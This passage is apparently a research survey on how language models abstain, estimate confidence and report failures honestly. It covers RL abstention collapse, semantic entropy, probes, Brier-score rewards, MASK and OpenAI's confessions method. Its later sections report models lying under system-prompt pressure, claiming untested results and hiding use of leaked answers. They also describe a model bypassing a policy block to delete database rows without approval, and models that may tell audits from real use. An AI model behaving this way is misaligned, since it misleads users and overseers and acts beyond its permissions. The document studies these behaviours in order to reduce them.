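The gain is the expected score from answering minus the score for abstaining, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. Once v has fallen below v₀, the second term pulls the model back toward answering. But both terms are multiplied by a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The pull toward the original model therefore weakens, along with the effect of the reward, as the model nearly stops answering, which is when the pull is most needed.

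This collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average compared with abstaining, the model has a separate option to abstain, and its decisions on different questions share the same internal settings. Because the settings are shared, a push to abstain on hard questions also affects the model's decisions on easy ones. Otherwise, the model would learn to abstain only on the hard questions.

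Jha and colleagues' results fit the condition about average score. Granite got 46.8% of the medical questions right when it could not abstain. This accuracy is above the threshold for r = −0.25, where Granite abstained on 7% of questions, and below the threshold for r = 0, where it abstained on 78%. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above the highest threshold of 65%, and never collapsed.

Che and colleagues tested the mechanism by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 easy questions that the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from 100% to less than 1%. It still answered them just as accurately when forced to, so it had not lost the knowledge. When the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median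 probability stayed at 100%.

A developer could easily miss the collapse because the training curve rises as the model becomes useless. If a model was losing points overall by answering every question, declining every question raises its average reward to zero. Some models recover. A 7-billion-weight version stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then began answering again, though the researchers ran this experiment only once.

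A large penalty for errors can also stop working once the model rarely answers, because each group of sampled responses then contains at most one answer among many abstentions. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a wrong answer the same score whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, so training moves the model toward a 50% confidence threshold for answering instead of the 90% the developer intended.

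Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and declining with its first word, and they designed the mix of questions so that answering would lose points on average. Models that decline in their own words may behave differently, although Gao and colleagues saw a similar collapse without this setup. TruthRL probably avoided the collapse because answering gained points on average with its retrieved passages and well-chosen questions.

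Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the finished system withholds answers whose confidence falls below a chosen level. In tests with the 1.5-billion-weight model, both accuracy and the share of questions answered rose.

### How reasoning training weakens abstention

Developers train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems, where answering "I don't know" usually earns no reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of this training on four small open models. They used about 40,000 competition problems and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

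To test the models, researchers had o3-mini turn solvable problems into unsolvable ones. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original, the numbers started at 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible, but a model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of human-written unsolvable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones and rewarded the model for declining them.

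| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Standard training | With 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics problems right (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Harder mathematics problems right (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| Competition problems right (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

The model improved on factual questions even though it was trained only on mathematics. But Shi and colleagues didn't test it on answerable factual questions, so it may have learned to decline factual questions in general. The model also gets no reward for abstaining on a solvable problem that is too hard for it. The training therefore teaches it to recognise questions with no answer rather than questions whose answers it doesn't know.

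The effect of adding unanswerable questions to training also depends on the starting model. When 10% of its training problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B still declined only 4% of the word problems, and it needed about 30% before it declined often. Zhang and colleagues added 30% unanswerable questions to the training of their search models. The model trained from scratch then declined 52.2% of test questions, while the one that had first imitated a stronger model declined 1.8%.

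Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal signals that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers still don't acknowledge it. If so, this failure comes partly from what training rewards, and not only from limits on what the models can detect.

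Reasoning and abstention are compatible, however. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini are reasoning models, yet the second declined far more of the SimpleQA questions.

Pan and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 on parts of AbstentionBench. The table shows how often each model declined questions it should have declined.

| Kind of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
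| Answer unknown to anyone | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Mathematics problem with missing information | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Outdated facts | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

All three models answered about a third of the mathematics problems that lacked necessary information. The low figures for outdated facts are harder to interpret, since a newer model may have learned the current answer and need not decline. The percentages suggest that each row is based on only a few dozen questions. A small Llama model judged the replies, and in an earlier check it agreed with people only 82.3% of the time.

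### What developers disclose

Meta has given the most detailed public account of training a released model to decline questions. For Llama 3, it took questions the model consistently answered wrongly and trained the model on examples of declining them, a procedure that resembles R-Tuning. Meta didn't report how often the finished model declined questions it could have answered.

In an article accompanying the Haiku research, Anthropic says that it trained Claude not to hallucinate, with fairly successful but imperfect results, and that Claude often declines when it doesn't know an answer. The article doesn't describe the examples or rewards that produced this behaviour. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 system card that it trained the models to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on stored knowledge. It doesn't say how it scored abstentions, so the jump in abstention from o4-mini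 to GPT-5-thinking-mini can't be traced to a particular reward.

Most of the TruthRL researchers work at Meta, and several of the AWA-RL researchers work at Alibaba. But their papers report experiments on openly available models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and aren't evidence that either company uses these rewards in its products.

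## Estimating and stating confidence

A model with a 60% chance of being right can give its answer and state its confidence, rather than answering flatly or saying "I don't know". Alternatively, the software around it can withhold answers below a chosen level of confidence, as Che and colleagues propose. Both approaches need a number that tracks how often the model is right. Developers can get one by sampling several answers to the same question, reading the model's activations, or asking the model for a percentage.

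### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. The share of samples that agree with it serves as a measure of confidence. Agreement is easy to count when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but when they are free text, software that compares only the wording would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers.

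Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and if they do, the software puts them in the same group. Entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

entropy = −Σ (group's share × ln of group's share)

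Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened. It answers 1932 seven times, 1933 twice and 1923 once.

| Answer | Samples | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 1933 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1923 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. This simple version only counts samples, while the full version also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer. The two performed about equally well, and the simple one works even when the developer doesn't reveal the model's probabilities.

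Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from around 2023, using five sets of questions. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy calculated from the wording alone averaged 0.69.

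The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the groups can also depend on the order in which the software processes the answers. Their method lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

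Estimating confidence in long answers takes more steps. To check biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers turned each claim into questions, much as Tian and colleagues did, and sampled three new answers to every question. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and if they all differ in meaning, the software also has to compare 45 pairs in both directions. To reduce the computation, researchers have tried a check with only two samples on four frontier models.

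### Errors that the model repeats

If the model gives the same wrong year ten times, the entropy is 0 and the answer looks as safe as possible. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The method misses misconceptions learned from thousands of web pages, because they don't vary like this.

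On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, semantic entropy had a ranking score of only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a comparison by Tan and colleagues, who sampled fifteen answers per question. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that all fifteen repeated. The second score is below chance (0.5) because a repeated error has the lowest possible entropy, while right answers usually vary a little.

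Models can repeat an answer consistently and still be wrong. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the answers that models repeated with the same meaning were wrong in some datasets. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites work by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, so models had partly been agreeing on a position in the list.

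Larger models don't seem to solve this, since Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors stayed level or increased with size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* argues that reasoning makes wrong answers more consistent. If that is right, agreement among answers is a weaker sign of correctness in the models developers now sell.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Probes on a model's activations can detect uncertainty without sampling extra answers. Goodfire used such probes to provide training rewards. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used them to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was writing.

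Researchers had open models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or reference and marked it as supported or not. They used these labels to train a probe that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of error. Each name or date gets the highest score found within it, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. For a stronger version of the probe, they also made small changes to the model's weights, with a penalty that keeps its answers close to the original model's.

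The table gives ranking scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The result on mathematics is surprising because the probes were not trained on mathematical solutions, and those solutions contain no invented names. The probes may respond to something more general than invented details.

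A probe with a ranking score of 0.90 still makes many mistakes in use. On the long factual answers, a setting that wrongly flags 10% of the supported names catches 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 100 names, ten of them invented, the probe would flag about seven invented names and nine supported ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

The labels are also imperfect. A person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some falsehoods also contain nothing invented, such as an answer that credits a real chemist with a real prize that someone else won.

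Obeso and colleagues also had the software stop an answer and print "I don't know" when the probe's score passed a limit. Without the probe, Llama attempted about 80% of SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the limit raised the share of attempts that were right, but settings that meaningfully reduced errors also blocked about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes aren't reliable enough for production.

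A probe trained on one model usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of its normal result on text generated by another. A developer could therefore check a closed model's answers by running them through an open model with a probe attached, though the second model would have to process all of the text.

Some earlier work used activations to change answers instead of flagging them. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which finds a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones and shifts the activations towards the true side as the model writes. Anthropic's Haiku experiment also steered activations, but towards a false answer, when it made the model invent a sport for Michael Batkin. Steering can only bring out knowledge that the model already has but doesn't use, and stronger steering makes answers less helpful.

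### Asking the model how sure it is

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied two ways for a model to estimate whether its answers are correct. For P(True), they showed the model a question, several of its own sampled answers and one answer to judge, and asked whether that answer was true. The probability the model gave to "true" served as its confidence in that answer. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they trained the model to predict whether it would get a question right.

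Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with P(True) and a simplified version of P(IK), both of which had average ranking scores of about 0.7. The simplified P(IK) did worse on kinds of question that were missing from its training data. This is a serious weakness because users most need a warning on unfamiliar questions. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew.

A chatbot can also state its confidence in an answer, for example by writing "80%", which requires no access to its internal probabilities. But the later stages of training distort both the stated confidence and the internal probabilities. The best-known case is GPT-4, which lost calibration after reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. On MMLU, the stages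 after pretraining raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also increased calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the question in chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

One comparison suggests that preference training is a cause of poor calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were both better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was badly miscalibrated. This makes sense because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reward a model for matching the probabilities in its data, while DPO rewards it for favouring one answer over another.

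Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model the same answer, either as its own earlier reply or as a suggestion in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence without training by presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a percentage.

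### Rewarding accurate percentages

Developers can also train a model to give better percentages. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, then scored both:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of weather forecasts and other predictions. When q is 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. When q is 0.1, a wrong answer scores only −0.01.

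Suppose the model's answer has a true chance of 0.6 of being right. Its expected reward is

0.6 − 0.6(1 − q)² − 0.4q² = 0.36 − (q − 0.6)²

The squared term on the right can't be negative, so the reward is highest when it is zero, at q = 0.6.

| Stated confidence q | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q equals p, which gives p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

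Both parts of the reward are needed. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods left this loophole open. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, another standard choice, would reopen it. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would then earn −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence.

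The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested it on those questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
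| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Brier penalty added | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Improving calibration on HotpotQA therefore lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other sets, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse than no training, while the Brier penalty roughly halved the calibration error. An error of 21 points is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

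The calibration error of 3 points also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA question would have almost no calibration error, but its percentages would be useless for deciding which answers to check. The trained model's ranking score was 0.69, so it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well.

Most of the gain came from the reward and little from extra reasoning. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 37 points to 34. When told to skip the analysis, the model trained with the Brier penalty still had an error of only 9 points, and its answers fell from 249 tokens to 113. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same penalty and also has the model state confidence in its reasoning.

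### Drafting, checking and revising

A system can also act on low confidence in an answer before the user sees it. The best-known method is chain-of-verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues. As *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes it, the model writes a draft, writes questions to check its facts, answers each question separately, and writes a corrected version.

Suppose the draft includes the claim that a botanist was born in Leeds in 1871. The model would answer one of the questions, "Where was she born?", without the draft in its input. If the new answer is York, the revision can drop or hedge the claim. Leaving out the draft matters because a model tends to continue in line with what it has already written and, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed, is overconfident in its own replies.

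Writing and checking a draft with five claims takes eight steps: the draft, the list of questions, five answers and the revision. The model can answer the five questions at the same time, so the user waits for about four steps instead of one, but the developer pays for all eight. *LLMs in Cloud* describes the reduction in errors as significant and the added cost and delay as substantial.

The checks draw on the same stored knowledge as the draft, so they won't catch a misconception in that knowledge. Letting the model search at the third step can fix this, but retrieval takes extra time and computation. A fluent account of what the model checked doesn't guarantee that the answer is reliable either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) advises against treating well-written self-correction as a sign of reliability unless someone has shown that the two are correlated.

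### Frontier models' percentages in 2026

The most favourable recent results come from *ConfidenceBench* by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026). They gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions involved mental simulation or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Lower Brier scores are better, and guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an average score of 0.1875.

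Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. It stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence in nearly every answer.

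The two leading models look far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results that Scale AI published in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46% of the questions right with a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34% right with an error of 46. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since one investigation suggested that about 30% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The type of question probably matters more, because a hard chemistry problem looks like something a model can solve, while obviously nobody can recall the colour of a kiosk.

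A model can also seem well calibrated because the questions are easy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on reading charts and on finding facts in a folder of financial documents. On the charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. On the documents, it was right 82.9% of the time when the folder held only the relevant files and 78.9% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez writes that models working with the documents state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident even on the charts, where it stated 97.8% confidence and was right 84.3% of the time. Sánchez works for a company that builds this kind of audit, and he reports that some of his conclusions depend on how the software graded the answers.

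The largest gap between stated confidence and results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures about curved spaces that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that had already been solved or were badly stated. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

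Its estimates were still useful for choosing where to start. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). The ranking score was 0.71. The gap between its estimates and its results may be partly due to how the list was made, because choosing problems with high estimates also favours problems whose estimates are too high.

This pattern, in which more confident answers are more often right but the percentages are wrong, is the easier one to fix. With enough graded answers of the same kind, a developer can learn that "80%" from this model means about 40% and correct for it. No such correction helps if the order is wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six models on the narrow task of judging which of several texts a teenager had written. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher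 on wrong answers, so sending their low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would not have singled out the errors.

More computation improves confidence estimates on some tasks and worsens them on others. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and 0.117 at standard, but 0.121 at high. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' stated confidence before and after they attempted each problem. Confidence generally fell after the attempt, which improved calibration, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially less well calibrated on logic problems.

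### What products show the user

Google's retrieval system for business customers includes a verification pass that checks each draft for missing information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have said publicly that their chatbots use semantic entropy, activation probes or a Brier reward to estimate confidence.

Chatbot users rarely see confidence stated as a percentage. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant should express doubt in ordinary words unless someone asks for numbers. Such words are hard to check because they don't correspond to fixed probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models choose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", and had to decide for themselves that "somewhat high" meant 67%. Readers similarly have to guess how much confidence "I think" indicates in a chatbot's answer.

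## Training models to report false premises, missing inputs and their own failures

Stating confidence helps when a model is unsure of a fact, but a model can also make false statements by contradicting or omitting information it already has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from an early version of the model, which rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. Its testing notes claimed that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code in that session.

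The model could have avoided this claim just by writing that it hadn't tested anything. More stored knowledge or a search would not have helped. Similarly, a model may accept a mistaken premise that it would correct if asked directly, or describe an attachment that the user forgot to include.

### Questions that assume something false

Anthropic tests models on questions with false premises, like the one about Marie Curie refusing her second Nobel Prize. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview scored 80.0% on this test, and the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 76.0%. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by much more on the factual questions of 100Q-Hard, about 19 points.

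More stored knowledge should help a model that doesn't know a premise is false, but not one that knows and goes along with the user anyway. Training can encourage the second failure. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer often combines correctness, helpfulness, safety and user preferences. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how models can become overly agreeable when user preferences count for too much in the reward.

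The honesty sections of Anthropic's later system cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 don't give a false-premise score. Anthropic reports a related test for Opus 5. A teammate gives Claude a command for a program it did not see in training and asks for something similar. The teammate's command wouldn't have worked, so a new command that copies its pattern would repeat the mistake, and running it might change the system. Claude should read the documentation first. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum of 5, higher than any earlier Claude model. The test is easier in one respect than correcting a user's history, because Claude can check the documentation.

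### Contradicting itself under pressure

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its statements under pressure. The pressure can come from the user or the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation begins.

Suppose that, when asked a neutral question, a model answers that astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. A system prompt then describes it as a writer for a website that claims the landings were a hoax, and a user asks what happened. If the model writes that the landings were faked, it contradicts its earlier answer and fails.

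The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model doesn't contradict itself, so a model can pass by avoiding the question under pressure or by giving the same false answer both times. Anthropic published these failure rates, which it calls lying rates, in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Contradicted its own stated belief |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.4% |
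| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% |

Anthropic used 904 public prompts, so the difference between the first two models is about 12 prompts and could be due to chance. The larger differences don't match the differences in the models' factual knowledge. On a factual test without search, Sonnet 5 had the fewest right answers of these seven models, 46.9% compared with about 73% for Mythos 5, but it contradicted itself much less often.

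Opus 5 did slightly worse on MASK than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, but better than the other models Anthropic compared. Mythos 5.1 later had a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview, which implies that it contradicted itself more often than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic traced the change to system prompts that asked the model to claim, for example, that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 identified the claim as false in its written reasoning but made it anyway, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

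Such an answer doesn't always deceive anyone. A novelist who asks for a speech by a character who denies the Moon landing knows the speech is false. But people using a product normally can't see the developer's system prompt, so they may take the same speech for the assistant's own view. MASK measures contradiction, not whether a reader would believe the false answer. Anthropic treats the result as a regression, which fits its rule that Claude should assert only what it believes to be true.

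These aren't results for Anthropic's newest model. The company announced a successor in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Missing files and tools

A user may ask for a summary of a report and forget to attach it, or send a template without filling in the client's name. Anthropic's input-hallucination tests include prompts like these, along with tasks that need a tool the model doesn't have. A model's score is the share of prompts on which it doesn't invent what is missing.

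In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on prompts with a missing attachment or detail and 84.8% on prompts with a missing tool. On the missing-tool prompts, Opus 4.6 scored 26.0%, below the older Opus 4.5 at 35.1%, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. Mythos Preview reported that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, whereas earlier models often invented a result.

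Pretraining may contribute to models inventing tool output. In records of people working at a computer, output usually follows a command, so a model that predicts text will readily write the output itself. Later training has to teach it that only the real tool can supply that output.

Anthropic measured input hallucination in Mythos 5.1 as part of a broader automated audit. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions with Mythos 5.1, based on about 2,100 scenarios, playing users and sometimes simulating tools. A judge model scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 invented inputs significantly less than previous models.

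The judge scored every session on nearly every kind of behaviour, even when the scenario gave little opportunity for it. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models, not for estimating how often users will encounter an invented file. Claude models can also sometimes tell an audit from real use. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 could distinguish wholly simulated conversations from real ones, so it may behave differently with users than it did in the audit.

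OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which the model receives a task that would normally require a search but has no search tool. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge the missing tool in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times that of its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

An answer can fail this test even if every fact in it is correct. Someone who asks for today's exchange rate needs to know if the model gave a figure from memory, even when the figure happens to be right. The test also doesn't measure whether Astra knows more than Sol, because either model can pass by reporting that search didn't work.

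OpenAI ran the test without the developer prompt its products normally use, which includes instructions meant to prevent deception, and every task involved a broken tool. Therefore, neither model's result is an estimate of how often ChatGPT misleads its users. A tenfold difference could be between 50% and 5% or between 1% and 0.1%, and these would have very different consequences for someone relying on the newer model.

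### False reports of finished work

Many coding tasks end with the model reporting what it did. The user may rely on this report without reading the code, so a false claim that all tests passed can do more damage than an admission that they failed.

OpenAI's coding-deception test counts misleading claims in these final messages, such as false reports that the model completed an action, checked its work, had access to a tool or is still working in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks likely to produce such claims and again omitted the standard developer prompt, so it doesn't expect similar rates in normal use.

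On September 22, OpenAI added a note that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The fourfold and tenfold differences come from the card's main text and shouldn't be compared with results from the revised tests.

Anthropic looked for similar claims during reinforcement learning, using an automated classifier to flag episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On training tasks that the compared models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases, so it probably missed others.

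A model's report can also mislead by omission. In another Anthropic test, the files supplied for a coding task contained the answer, for instance in a newer version of the software. The model could find it without breaking out of its restricted environment, and the test measured whether it told the user where the solution came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. This rate was lower than for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. It was higher than for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, but the sample was too small for those differences to be statistically significant.

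If a user asks for a new repair and the model copies an existing one, the code may work, but the user gets the wrong idea of what the model can do. A classifier that looks for contradictions might miss this, because a final message that says only "the bug is fixed" is true.

A model can make a similar omission when it analyzes data. Suppose four temperature sensors each read 20 degrees and a fifth is broken. If existing code records the broken sensor as zero, the average is 16 instead of 20. Anthropic gives Claude small programs with flaws like this and tests whether it warns the user or corrects the result. When Claude models failed, they had usually noticed the questionable logic but reported the resulting numbers anyway.

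Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on this than Opus 4.8, but better than earlier models. Opus 5 identified the flaws in every case, though Anthropic describes them as obvious, and real data often contain less obvious ones.

### Evidence from the model's activations

The claim about the browser game could have been a mistake about earlier events in the session. Anthropic investigated such cases with a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into short English descriptions. While the early version of Mythos 5.1 was writing its testing notes, these descriptions indicated that the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing an account of the experiment.

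During an expense audit, an early version of Opus 5 noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt and that adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the warning. At the point where the model wrote its plan, the autoencoder produced the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although the task hadn't mentioned a grader.

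Not every false claim fits this pattern. In another task, a policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a database. The model used a workaround without asking, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as having approved this, although the user had not. Training a model to admit violations it has registered may not help when it mistakenly believes it had permission.

A trained system generates these descriptions, and they may misrepresent the activations. Anthropic mostly analysed early versions of the models, and it selected transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. The examples show that a signal of fabrication can accompany a false report, but not how common this is in released models.

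### Confessions

A model might report its failures more honestly if admitting them couldn't lower its score. OpenAI tested this idea in December 2025 with a method it calls confessions. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, the confession, which is rewarded during training only for honesty.

The method has five steps:

1. The model answers the user, and the training system scores the answer in the usual way.
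2. A system message asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties.
5. Training applies this score only to the report, leaving the answer's reward unchanged.

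In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its reasoning that exact counts are hard to ensure. It then labels the sentences 12 and 18, although they don't all have those lengths. A careless grader might accept the labels. When asked for a report, the model writes that it didn't meet the requirement.

If the report's score affected the answer's reward, the model would have a reason to hide the false labels. With separate rewards, it can earn points for the letter and more for admitting that the labels are false. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that the person who confesses also keeps what they gained from the offence.

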